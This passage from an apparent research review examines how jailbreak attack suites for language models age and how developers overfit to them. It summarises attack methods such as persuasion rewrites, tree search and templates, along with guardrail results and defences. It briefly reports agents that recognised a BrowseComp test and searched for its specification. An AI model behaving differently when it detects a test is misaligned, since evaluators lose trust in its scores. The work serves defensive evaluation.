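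Part of the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks comes from using weak fixed attacks, as the persuasion results show. In the persuasion method, an attacking model rewrites a request once to make it more persuasive and never sees the target's answer, so the attack is fixed. Against Fable 5.1, it worked almost as often as tree search, an adaptive attack. A suite of encodings might have missed this weakness to persuasion, but a suite of persuasive rewrites would have found most of what tree search found.

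Fable 5.1 may only look weaker than Fable 5 because Franco attacked it with a newer model, which may have been more persuasive. The newer attacker doesn't explain why persuasion worked almost as well as tree search on Fable 5.1, since the same model ran both attacks. But Franco also changed the model that guided the tree search, and a worse guide could have made the search less effective.

### Replies to the argument

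A fixed suite can support the claim that people who copy known attacks will usually fail. Someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum and gives up when it fails poses much the same test as a fixed suite, and there may be many such attackers. Even people who are free to adapt often fail, as about three quarters of the participants in Gray Swan's contest never broke a model. Nasr and colleagues accept part of this argument, and recommend filters as a limited protection against unsophisticated attackers. But a fixed suite can't support a broader claim, because nobody has measured what share of real attackers adapt, and a single attacker who does can post a working prompt for everyone else to copy.

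Adaptation also costs money, and a defence that can be broken is still useful if it makes attacks expensive enough. The available figures suggest the cost is often low. In Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the search attack typically needed between 13 and 110 queries for the cases it broke, depending on the model and defence. If each query cost 10 cents, including the attacking model's work, that would be between \$1.30 and \$11. Franco's successes usually came within one or two rewrites. These figures exclude failed attacks, so the average cost per success is higher. A fixed suite can't measure this cost. FAR.AI's price estimates, for example, assume an attacker who never revises anything. Testers therefore have good reason to run adaptive attacks and report what they cost.

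A related complaint is that a test with an unlimited budget doesn't show how hard an attack is. Nasr and colleagues say they tested whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. A buyer who expects amateurs and petty fraudsters learns little from an attack that needs the model's weights and breaks every model. The complaint is fair for Schwinn and Geisler's attack, but less so for the search attack, which had a limit of 800 queries and usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. The best answer is to report how the attacker's success rate changes with budget. Let $A(b)$ be the share of cases that an attacker can break after reading at most $b$ of the target's responses. A fixed suite estimates $A(0)$, and an adaptive test can add $A(10)$, $A(100)$ and so on. Buyers could then look up the result for the budget they expect their attackers to have.

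The strongest argument for fixed attacks is that adaptive results are hard to repeat and compare. Zhang and colleagues built their suite in advance for this reason, and they note that small changes in an attack's settings can greatly change its success rate. Human testers are even less consistent. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, participants attacked six models with and without the PromptGuard filter. For five of the six, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the filter than without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The filter is unlikely to have made the model that much easier to attack, so the difference probably came from who took part and how much practice they had.

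This is a good reason to keep fixed suites for comparing models and for checking whether an update has reopened an old weakness. They can't replace adaptive testing for finding out whether a determined attacker would succeed, and Zhang and colleagues say their suite doesn't replace red-teaming. Testers can make adaptive results easier to compare by using the same attacking model, query limit and judge for every target, and by repeating each search several times. They can also save the prompts that worked so others can check them. But if the attacking program never changes, developers can build defences that stop that program and little else, so Nasr and colleagues warn against treating resistance to their own attacks as a goal.

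## How attack suites go out of date

For more than a decade, researchers tested network intrusion detectors on datasets from the early 1990s that had become obsolete within two years, according to *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes the same risk in tests of AI agents and calls it "temporal staleness". An attack suite becomes stale when attackers, models or the uses of models change and its score stops tracking the danger.

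Suppose attackers have several methods, and method $i$ succeeds on the current model at rate $a_i$. Let $s_i$ be that method's share of the suite and $w_i$ its share of real attacks. Then

$$\text{suite ASR}=\sum_i s_i a_i,\qquad \text{real success rate}=\sum_i w_i a_i.$$

A suite's shares $s_i$ stay fixed, but attackers keep changing the $w_i$. If half the suite is role-play and half is ciphers, attackers use the same mix, and both methods work 40% of the time, then the suite's ASR and the success rate of real attacks are both 40%. Two years later, both methods may work only 5% of the time, while 70% of attackers have switched to a new method that works 60% of the time. The suite's ASR is then 5%, but real attacks succeed 43.5% of the time.

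### Three explanations for a falling ASR

A table showing an ASR of 40% on last year's model and 5% on this year's doesn't explain the drop. The new model may be more robust in general. If so, it should also resist attacks that nobody had thought of when its developer trained it. To check, a tester can run an adaptive attack on both models with the same budget and see whether it succeeds less often on the new one. Newer models don't always do better. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* reports 620 confirmed harmful answers from Fable 5 and 1,282 from its successor, Fable 5.1, even though Fable 5.1 faced half as many kinds of attack. However, the attacking model was also newer in the Fable 5.1 test.

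The developer may instead have blocked the known attacks one by one. A tester can check by rewording them, for example by giving a role-play new characters or replacing one cipher with another. If the reworded attacks work and the originals don't, the developer has blocked particular wordings without fixing the weakness. Another sign is that the model refuses harmless requests placed in the old templates. Maple and colleagues suggest reading jailbreak scores alongside scores for general ability, because a system could resist every jailbreak by refusing all requests, which would make it useless.

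Attackers may also have moved to methods the suite lacks. That can't by itself lower the suite's attack success rate, since its prompts stay the same. But attackers tend to abandon methods that developers have blocked, so a falling success rate and a shift in methods often occur together. To detect the shift, a tester needs a sample of recent real attacks. The tester can count how many use methods missing from the suite, then run those attacks on the model. If the missing methods are common and succeed more often than the suite does, the suite is out of date.

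An ASR can also fall because of how the makers chose the prompts. They usually keep prompts that worked on the models they had, and some of those prompts exploited quirks that no other model shares. Only 151 of the 3,212 prompts that Chang and colleagues tested worked at least nine times in ten on each of twelve models. A suite chosen this way should therefore do slightly worse on any new model, even one as weak as the old ones. The loss is probably small for a large, varied suite, which transfers more reliably than any single prompt. A tester can measure the loss by running the suite on an old model that the makers didn't use to choose the prompts.

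### How jailbreaks changed during 2023

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. They used the first month of data to train a small language model to tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts, then tested it on the other nine months. The detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

A detector trained on old jailbreaks has much the same limitation as a suite built from them, because both cover only what attackers were doing at the time. The rising miss rate is therefore evidence that attackers changed their methods. They changed slowly enough that the original detector still recognised about 94% of jailbreaks after nine months, and retraining it every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, kept it up to date. Over the whole period, the retrained detector caught 99.7%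 of jailbreaks and the original caught 95.8%, with each wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless prompts.

Retraining didn't prepare the detector for an unfamiliar kind of attack. Piet and colleagues tested it on prompts from two automated methods absent from the data, GCG and AutoDAN. It caught 14% of the GCG prompts that drew harmful answers from a model and 10% of the AutoDAN ones. A second program did much better by ignoring the wording. It separated the trick from the harmful request, combined the trick with ten other harmful requests, and checked whether a model answered them. It caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the AutoDAN ones, but missed more of the ordinary jailbreaks than the detector did. A suite probably ages similarly, slowly while attackers vary familiar ideas and then abruptly when a new method spreads.

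The timing in this dataset is partly simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from a simulation that drew ten a day from 76 prompts on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for prompts that worked. Piet and colleagues assumed that half of attackers choose prompts by total votes and the other half by how fast the votes are rising. They also left out multi-turn conversations, computer-generated attacks and jailbreaks written for a single request. The real mix of attacks may have changed faster than their figures suggest, and attackers who now use AI models to write prompts could change it faster still.

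### Eleven attacks on models old and new

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied 11 published jailbreak methods to 60 harmful requests and tried the resulting 660 attacks on four Llama models and eight GPT models. The attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, and this trend was clearest within each family.

Huang and colleagues used the same strict judge for every model, counting an attack as a success only if the answer fully met the original request. Under this judge, several methods had much lower attack success rates than the papers that introduced them had reported. Someone comparing a rate published in 2023 with a rerun in 2026 could easily conclude that the model had become safer when the rate had dropped because the judge was stricter.

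The strictness makes the decline more convincing. Huang and colleagues found that small models sometimes resisted an attack only because they couldn't follow its complicated instructions. Newer models are usually more capable, so they should give fuller answers when they comply, which would raise their ASR. However, the judge may be less accurate on newer models because it was trained on answers by Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-4o mini. It agreed with people on 95% of 330 difficult answers, but those all came from GPT-4o mini.

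The decline could mean that models have become more robust in general, or that developers have blocked these attacks one by one. All 11 methods were public, so developers could have trained against them, and Huang and colleagues didn't test reworded versions. The gap between resisting known attacks and resisting new ones can be very large. MetaSecAlign's extra training, for example, stopped most standard attacks but hardly any adaptive ones. *JailMeter* doesn't show whether attackers have moved to other methods, because it has no data on what attackers use.

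Some of the decline may also come from poor transfer. Huang and colleagues used Llama 2 7B Chat or GPT-4o mini wherever a method needed a model to write or tune its prompts, and the newest models probably differ most from those two. Their data could partly test the remaining explanations, since they sorted both the methods and the models by date. A model that resists methods published before and after its release equally well is probably more robust in general. If it resists only the earlier methods, its developer has probably blocked them.

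### AIR-BENCH Live

AIR-BENCH 2024 tests whether models refuse requests in 314 narrow categories of risk taken from government regulations and company policies. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to keep the benchmark current with very little human work. A program searches 16 policy sources for new rules, and its first run added 21 categories, including the theft of a model's weights and autonomous cyberattacks.

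Naphade and colleagues also replaced every old prompt. GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight candidates for each category, using a random persona each time to vary the phrasing. The larger GPT-5.4 criticised each candidate, and the smaller model rewrote it once or twice. A filter removed words such as "fictional", which make a request sound less serious. GPT-5.4-mini then wrote a second version of each prompt that opened with an appeal to authority. This was the only jailbreak technique in the set. Another model then translated all the prompts into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese.

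To see whether the new prompts were harder, the team ran the old and new English prompts on the same 14 models with the same judge. A refusal scored 1, a partial or evasive answer 0.5 and full compliance 0, so higher scores mean safer responses. The average score was 0.06 lower on the new prompts.

| Model | 2024 prompts | New prompts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.64 | +0.03 |
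| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 | −0.20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.74 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | −0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 | +0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The two perfect scores came entirely from moderation filters, which blocked every prompt before it reached GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. The scores therefore don't show how either model would have answered. The filters even stopped every request for advice in heavily regulated industries, a category in which several other models complied almost every time. Filters that strict might also block many legitimate questions, but Naphade and colleagues didn't measure this.

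The perfect score does not hold for every way of reaching the model. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, Opus 4.8 produced 1,315 confirmed harmful answers, presumably because the requests, attacks or access route were different. A suite's ASR can also drop to zero because a company has put a filter in front of an unchanged model, so testers should record blocked prompts separately from the model's own refusals.

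### Does a change of 0.06 refute the staleness worry?

Replacing the two-year-old prompts changed the scores by only 0.06, much less than expected if the old prompts had become useless. This is some evidence that plain harmful requests age slowly. That makes sense, because a request for help with fraud remains a fair test of refusal for as long as people want to commit fraud.

But some models changed more than the average suggests. Leaving out the two models that were never exposed to the prompts raises the average drop only to 0.07, but three models, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1, account for more than 60% of the total drop. Among the 12 exposed models, Kimi K2 fell from second safest to seventh, and 15 of the 66 pairs changed order, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.55. A buyer who relied on the old prompts could therefore have chosen the wrong model, despite the small average drop.

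Chance and the new categories also affect these numbers. With 670 new English prompts, a model's score has a margin of error of up to about 0.04, so changes of 0.02 or 0.03 could be due to chance. And 42 of those prompts belong to the 21 categories that the 2024 set doesn't cover. If a model scored 0.5 lower on those prompts than on the rest, they alone would lower its average by 0.03.

The more basic problem is that this experiment compares two sets of prompts on one group of models, which doesn't show whether either set tracks what real attackers can do. A language model generated the new prompts with one mild jailbreak technique, and they weren't drawn from recent attacks. The small change is therefore weak evidence about plain requests, the subject of *AIR-BENCH Live*, and almost no evidence about attack suites, which go out of date because their methods do.

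Translating the prompts lowered at least one model's score more than rewriting them did. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 0.02 when the English prompts changed. On the new prompts, it scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 over all four languages, which implies an average of about 0.49 in the other three.

### Ways to renew a suite

Regeneration, as in AIR-BENCH Live, replaces every prompt in the suite at once. This is inexpensive when a language model writes the prompts. Jailbreak Distillation can similarly rebuild its suite from newer attack methods. But the new prompts have the generator's limitations. Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that a generator may share biases with the model under test, so both could miss the same weaknesses. They suggest using varied models and training data to reduce that risk.

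Testers can also keep the old prompts and add new ones as new methods appear, but the suite then grows more expensive to run, and the old prompts that nearly every model now resists lower the ASR. For example, if 200 current attacks succeed 40% of the time and 800 old ones always fail, the ASR is 8%.

Sampling from real use comes closest to measuring the actual danger. Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes with what people buy. A tester who knows each method's current share $w_i$ can reweight the old results, but this gives no estimate for methods missing from the suite. The data are also hard to get. Piet and colleagues say that the most accurate test would use traffic from companies that serve models, but privacy concerns prevent this. Public collections need a lot of cleaning. Of 2,674 distinct prompts that one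 collection labelled as jailbreaks, Piet and colleagues could use only about 900. A company's own records include only the attacks that a person or program noticed.

### Keeping scores comparable

All three methods make it harder to compare new scores with old ones. The MLCommons benchmark has this problem because almost everything in it changed between versions. Changing the evaluation procedure can be enough, even if the attacks stay the same. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), such a change moved one family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom. Repeating plain requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check looked only for refusal phrases, but 50% of the time when a language model judged the answers. Testers can avoid part of this problem by saving the models' answers so that a new judge can rescore them.

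Something else has to stay the same, either some of the prompts or some of the models. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains how models can link two versions of a test. If the same models take both versions, the difference in their scores shows how much harder one version is. Open models are best for this because anyone can keep an exact copy, whereas companies withdraw closed models.

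Suppose an old open model has an ASR of 30% on version 1 of a suite and 45% on version 2. A new model has an ASR of 18% on version 2. To estimate what it would have scored on version 1, the tester can use the *Rasch model*, which psychologists developed for exams. It gives the probability that a model with safety $\theta$ resists a prompt of difficulty $\beta$ as

$$\Pr(\text{resists})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

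Only the difference $\theta-\beta$ matters, so if version 2 is harder by a fixed amount, the log-odds of a successful attack, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, rise by that amount for every model. For the old model, the log-odds rose by 0.65, from −0.85 to −0.20. Subtracting 0.65 from the new model's −1.52 gives −2.17, or an ASR of about 10% on version 1. The new model is considerably safer than a direct comparison of 18% with 30% would suggest.

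This calculation assumes that all prompts in a version are equally difficult and that the new version is harder by the same amount for every model. The second assumption can be badly wrong. In the AIR-BENCH Live results, the new prompts were harder for DeepSeek V3.2 and apparently slightly easier for Llama 3.3 70B, so the sign of the correction would depend on which of the two was used as the link. Using many link models is safer than relying on one.

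The other option is to keep some prompts. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) measured the difficulty of each prompt in a set by having nine open models answer it 40 times each. Adding a new prompt to the same scale requires another 360 answers from those models. The old prompts keep their difficulty ratings, and scores from different years remain on one scale.

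The reference models also go out of date. When Wang and colleagues tested five models from other families on harmful requests, three were safer than all nine reference models. Few of the existing prompts were difficult enough to place those three precisely, so the researchers had to search for harder ones. The method also assumes that a prompt's difficulty stays fixed. If a developer blocks one of the shared prompts, that prompt becomes much harder to use against that developer's models but not against other developers' models.

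Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend combining a stable core of tasks with a changing set of current ones. The core has to stay secret to be useful for long. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, rated how well 26 benchmarks guard against losing their value over time. AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, scored highest, with 75 out of 100, largely because it keeps its test materials private. AIR-BENCH, whose prompts are public, scored 4. These ratings are expert judgements about precautions, not measurements of how long benchmarks last, and one of the raters had helped to build AILuminate. Secrecy also doesn't slow changes in attackers' methods, so a prompt that no developer has seen still becomes less relevant when attackers stop using its method.

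## How developers overfit to known attacks

An attack suite can lose its value even while attackers' methods stay the same, because developers read published suites too. A developer *overfits* to a suite when the model's score on it improves more than the model's resistance to attacks the developer hasn't seen. If the ASR on the suite falls from $a_0$ to $a_1$ and the ASR of unseen attacks falls from $u_0$ to $u_1$, the amount of overfitting is

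$$(a_0-a_1)-(u_0-u_1).$$

MetaSecAlign's training cut the attack success rate of a standard template by 30 points but that of an adaptive attack by only 4. The 26-point difference is one measure of how much its developers overfitted to the standard template.

### How it happens

The most direct way to overfit to a test suite is to train on its prompts. A developer may do this on purpose, or by accident when the prompts are in training data collected from the web. Researchers also openly reuse test prompts as training data. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 100 HarmBench requests and tested them on 100 others. This is a sound design, but anyone who later runs all of HarmBench on those models will be testing them partly on their training data.

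A developer can keep every test request out of training and still train on the test's templates. A model that has learned to refuse a thousand requests inside one role-play template will probably refuse the next one too, whatever it asks for. A filter that blocks the word "pretend" has a similar effect and takes less work. Abdelnabi and colleagues hypothesize that learning the format of a computer security skills test could raise a model's score, even if the model never sees the test's questions.

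A test's judge can leak, just as its prompts can. McGregor and colleagues point out that a developer who has the judge can build it into the product and withhold every answer it would mark as unsafe. The product then gets a perfect score, even if the judge misses many harmful answers.

Choosing between versions of a model can also make it look safer than it is, even if nobody trains on the suite. Suppose a developer has ten versions, each with a true ASR of 10%, runs each on 200 prompts and releases the one with the lowest measured ASR. If the results are independent, the released version will have a measured ASR of about 7% on average, purely by luck. With 100 versions, it will be about 5%. On fresh prompts, the released version would still average 10%.

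Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, provide a real example. GuardNet is a program that detects jailbreaks and prompt injections. Its makers compared at least eight versions on the same 50 prompts and scored them by F1, which combines attacks caught ($TP$), false alarms ($FP$) and attacks missed ($FN$):

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

A perfect detector scores 1. The final version scored 0.77 with the usual alarm threshold and 0.92 with the threshold that worked best on those 50 prompts. On 200 prompts not used in its design, it scored only 0.71, even with a threshold chosen to suit them. Some of that drop is probably due to the difference in prompts, because the 200 were plain requests and the 50 included jailbreaks and injections.

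A developer that hosts its own model can learn test prompts from its logs. Staff who review the logs for abuse may find a tester's prompts, label them as attacks and add them to the next training set without knowing they came from a test. Outsiders can't tell whether this has happened. This is one reason MLCommons left hosted commercial models out of its first full release.

Finally, a model might recognise a familiar test and behave differently. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe agents taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. After processing about 30 million tokens, some agents recognised that they were being tested and searched the web for the test's specification. A model that recognised a jailbreak suite could refuse its prompts more reliably than a real attacker's. The BrowseComp case doesn't show that this happens, since those agents had processed far more text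 than a single jailbreak prompt contains.

### Guardrails on new prompts

Some evidence of overfitting comes from tests of *guardrails*, models that sort prompts into harmful and harmless so that a company can block the harmful ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones.

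Accuracy is misleading here because it also counts harmless prompts that a guardrail correctly allows. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the new ones were. A guardrail that allowed everything would therefore get 38% of the public prompts right and 7% of the new ones. Young's other figures allow a rough estimate of the share of attacks each guardrail caught.

| Guardrail | Public attacks caught | New attacks caught | Harmless prompts allowed |
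|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 90–91% | 29–36% | 91% |
| WildGuard-7B | 84–85% | 37–44% | 92% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 82–83% | 43–50% | 88% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 58–59% | 47–55% | 64% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 49–51% | 46–53% | 66% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 21–22% | 19–27% | 97% |

Qwen3Guard caught nine in ten public attacks but only about a third of the new ones, so its drop reflects a real decline in detection. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it caught about the same share of attacks in both sets, so its drop doesn't reflect worse detection of new attacks.

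The three guardrails that did best on public attacks lost the most on new ones, as they would if their developers had trained on public collections. But Young also wrote the new prompts in a different style, to sound like ordinary requests from professionals such as consultants or researchers, with few openly harmful words. One example in the paper is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?" Many people would consider that a fair question, and a guardrail might be right to allow it. A guardrail that was good at spotting open harm would lose its advantage on prompts like these, even if its developer had never seen a public test.

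LlamaGuard-3-1B and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B caught more of the new attacks than Qwen3Guard did, and Young suggests they may be better choices where a company expects new attacks. However, both wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless prompts, so they may have caught more attacks simply because they flagged more prompts overall. Qwen3Guard's developers probably did overfit somewhat, but this study can't show how much.

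Neves and colleagues report an even larger drop for Protectai-v2, a prompt-injection detector from another company. It scored an F1 of 1.000 on their 50 prompts, which partly repeat public attack patterns, and 0.000 on the other 200. They take this as evidence that the detector had memorised known attacks.

A difference in task could explain much of that result. Half of the 200 prompts were plain harmful requests and half were harmless ones, with no jailbreaks or injections. A program that looks for injected instructions should let plain requests through, and protectai-v2 let through all the harmful ones and 99% of the harmless ones. Its score of zero also depends on a fixed alarm threshold. Because half the prompts were harmful, a program that flagged everything would score 0.67, not far below GuardNet's 0.71. Neves and most of the other researchers work for a company developing a rival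 detector, which is another reason for caution.

A cleaner design is to train a detector on several collections of prompts, test it on one it hasn't seen, and repeat this for each collection in turn. Neves and colleagues cite a study by Fomin (2026) that did this and found that ordinary testing, in which the training and test prompts come from the same collections, inflated a measure of accuracy by up to 8.4 points. That difference is much smaller than a fall from 1 to 0, and more believable.

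### Rewording public prompts

If a model has memorised public prompts, rewording them should make the model easier to break. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, reworded prompts on a large scale while building safety data in 60 languages. A language model made a template from each prompt by blanking out the words that made it harmful, then filled the blanks with other harmful terms. It also paraphrased each template twice. Other models checked that the results were still harmful.

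They started from 200 plain requests in HarmBench and 500 prompts from WildGuardMix, a collection published partly as training data, whose prompts often wrap the request in a long story or role-play. For English prompts, the ASRs were:

| Model | HarmBench, public wording | HarmBench, reworded | WildGuardMix, public wording | WildGuardMix, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 8.0% | 6.7% | 11.9% |
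| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 5.3% | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 6.8% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

On HarmBench, rewording lowered the ASR for five of the seven models and raised it by only 0.2 points for the other two, so the models don't seem to have memorised its wording. On WildGuardMix, rewording raised the ASR for six of the seven and nearly doubled it for Llama. Memorised wording plausibly matters more for elaborate attacks than for plain requests, because a paraphrase of a plain request is nearly the same request.

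Another comparison by Neuwinger and colleagues makes overfitting a less certain explanation for WildGuardMix. They compared their main templates with the two paraphrases across all languages. The paraphrases of WildGuardMix prompts succeeded more often on all seven models, by 0.06 to 3.7 points. No developer could have trained on either version, because both were new. Paraphrasing therefore seems to make these attacks somewhat stronger for another reason, which could also explain much of the rise over the public wording.

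Olmo refused all 200 HarmBench requests in their public English wording and nearly all the reworded ones, but translated versions succeeded 13.7% of the time. Its safety training seems to have carried over to new English wording but not reliably to other languages. A tester therefore has to say which unseen attacks matter, because a test that only reworded the English prompts would have found no overfitting.

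### A better test for overfitting

To measure overfitting, a tester needs fresh prompts that match the public ones in difficulty and style. The surest way to get them is to write all the prompts together, split them at random, and publish only half. The halves then differ only by chance, so if a later model does much better on the public half, its developer has probably overfitted. Maple and colleagues say that AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, has more than 24,000 prompts per language, divided between a public practice set and a private test set. If MLCommons made that split at random, it could measure overfitting by comparing each model's scores on the two sets.

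If a suite is already public, someone has to write new prompts, following the original instructions as closely as possible. The match will never be perfect, so the tester should also run both sets on reference models whose training ended before the suite came out. Any difference between a reference model's scores on the two sets must come from the prompts.

Suppose the reference models have an ASR of 40% on the public prompts and 46% on the new ones, so the new prompts are slightly harder to resist. A recent model has an ASR of 5% on the public prompts and 25% on the new ones. We can use the log-odds calculation for linking two versions of a suite to estimate what the recent model's ASR on the new prompts would be if its developer hadn't overfitted. The reference models' log-odds rose by about 0.25, from −0.41 to −0.16. Adding the same rise to the recent model's −2.94 gives about −2.70, or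 an ASR of about 6%. The actual ASR of 25% is strong evidence of overfitting if the new prompts are equally well matched to the public ones for both kinds of model.

The sets also have to be large enough. At an ASR of around 10%, a tester needs about 280 prompts in each set to measure the difference between them to within 5 points, and nearly 7,000 in each to measure it to within 1 point. Young's 145 new prompts would have been too few to detect slight overfitting, even if they had matched the public ones.

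Fresh prompts that use the same templates as the public ones won't reveal overfitting to those templates, because a model that has learned them will do equally well on both sets. A tester can check for this by adding batches of prompts that differ more and more from the public suite. The first batch could put new requests in the old templates, the next could use new templates based on the same trick, and the last could use tricks that the suite lacks. The point at which the ASR jumps shows roughly how far the training has generalised.

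### The case for training on known attacks

Developers have good reasons to train on known attacks. Many attackers copy jailbreaks from the internet, and a developer that left those jailbreaks working to keep a test score meaningful would be putting the test ahead of its users. Training on known attacks might also teach a model to resist new ones. Nasr and colleagues' results are discouraging, because the three defences they broke that relied on training against attacks each failed at least 96% of the time. Han and colleagues got much better results.

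Han and colleagues studied *consistency training*, which teaches a model to respond to a jailbroken request as it would to the same request without the jailbreak. In the older form, a developer records the model's refusals of plain harmful requests and trains it to give the same refusals to the jailbroken versions. They suspected that this teaches the model to memorise surface features of the training examples.

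In their own form, the model writes its own answer $y$ to a jailbroken prompt $\tilde x$. A frozen copy of the original model then receives the bare request $x$ and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer. For token $t$, the difference is

$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde x)-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t},x),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_T$ is the frozen copy. If the model starts to comply, $\delta_t$ is large, because the frozen copy would have refused the bare request. Training pushes $\delta_t$ down. Since the model writes new answers at every step, it learns from its current mistakes instead of from a fixed list of examples.

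Han and colleagues trained the models on public jailbreaks that PAIR had produced for 100 HarmBench requests, then tested them on PAIR jailbreaks for 100 other requests. They also trained a separate attacking model against each defended model, rewarding the attacker for eliciting harmful answers.

| Model | Fixed attacks, no added training | Fixed attacks, older method | Fixed attacks, new method | Adaptive attacks, older method | Adaptive attacks, new method |
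|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 4% | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 36% | 0% | 1% | Near 0% | Near 0% |

The adaptive attacker wasn't weak, since it succeeded 97% of the time on average against the models with no added training. Training on old, fixed attacks therefore protected models well against new ones. On Qwen3-4B, the fixed attacks failed every time against both methods, and only the adaptive attacker exposed the older method's weakness.

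The paper gives inconsistent results for the older method under adaptive attack. The abstract reports that the defence held 87% of the time on average, but the introduction reports that the attacker succeeded on 87% of requests. The detailed results give an average attack success rate of 5%, which fits the figures for the individual models, so the introduction's figure is probably a mistake.

The older method got a good result on GPT-OSS, but it also reduced the model's accuracy to below 10% on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, and made it refuse many harmless requests. The new method preserved much more of the model's ability.

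The experiment doesn't establish that the new method stops adaptive attackers in general. The attacking model had only 7 billion parameters, and Han and colleagues chose how long to train it. The developers of circuit breakers also reported good results against their own attacks, but outsiders later raised the ASR to 100%. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a model trained on known attacks can resist other attacks too.

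Neuwinger and colleagues found both the benefits and the costs of such training. They trained several small models on their variations of WildGuardMix prompts and tested them on their variations of HarmBench requests. These figures cover three models that had already learned to follow instructions:

| Measure | Apertus 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench variations, ASR | 10.3% → 1.4% | 21.5% → 2.9% | 15.9% → 2.0% |
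| PolyTox, an outside test of toxic text (lower is safer) | 4.7 → 5.8 | 7.0 → 5.7 | 4.4 → 6.1 |
| Harmless HarmBench variations refused | 10.3% → 6.3% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 4.5% → 5.3% |
| Mathematics test (higher is better) | 63.3 → 51.4 | 83.0 → 76.2 | 84.0 → 68.5 |

The training generalised to the requests in the first row, which came from a different collection than the training data, and it helped about as much in languages it hadn't covered. But the same process and largely the same models produced the training and test variations, so they probably share a style. PolyTox came from elsewhere, and two of the three models did worse on it after training. This doesn't prove overfitting, because PolyTox measures a different kind of failure, but an outside set of jailbreaks would have been a better test than a second set from the same process.

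### Private tests and other remedies

Keeping test prompts private blocks the most direct routes to overfitting. BenchRisk, McGregor and colleagues' rating scheme for benchmarks, reflects this. It multiplies the severity of each possible failure by its likelihood to get a risk, and a benchmark earns points for precautions that reduce that risk. For example, unlimited repeat testing has a severity of 0.8 and a starting likelihood of 1, so its risk is 0.8. Restricting it lowers the likelihood to 0.3 and the risk to 0.24.

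Only AILuminate, with 75 out of 100, and the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, with 52, scored above 28 for longevity. The public version of ARC-AGI scored 9. This difference can't be evidence that secrecy works, because BenchRisk gives points for secrecy. McGregor and colleagues also looked at how quickly models' scores rose on seven benchmarks. The private ARC-AGI lasted longest, with comparatively little improvement between 2019 and mid-2024, but they say the sample is far too small for conclusions. The puzzles may also have been hard for the models of the time.

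A private prompt set stops being private once testers send it to a hosted model, so the strongest arrangement would use each set for one round of testing and then replace it. New prompts alone would remove only the benefit of memorising individual prompts. If the templates stay the same, or a public practice set also uses them, developers can still train the model on those templates.

Limiting repeat submissions reduces the role of luck in choosing the best version. In the earlier example, a developer allowed only one submission would have to choose a version by other means, and its expected score would be the true 10%. Reporting only an overall score also helps, because a developer who learns which prompts succeeded can fix exactly those.

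Some checks can catch overfitting after the fact. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend *canaries*, unique random strings that a tester hides in the test data. If a model can later reproduce one, its developer almost certainly trained on that data. Canaries work best for detecting accidental copying. They will miss a developer who removes the strings or rewrites the prompts, so a model's failure to reproduce a canary is little evidence that its developer didn't use the test data.

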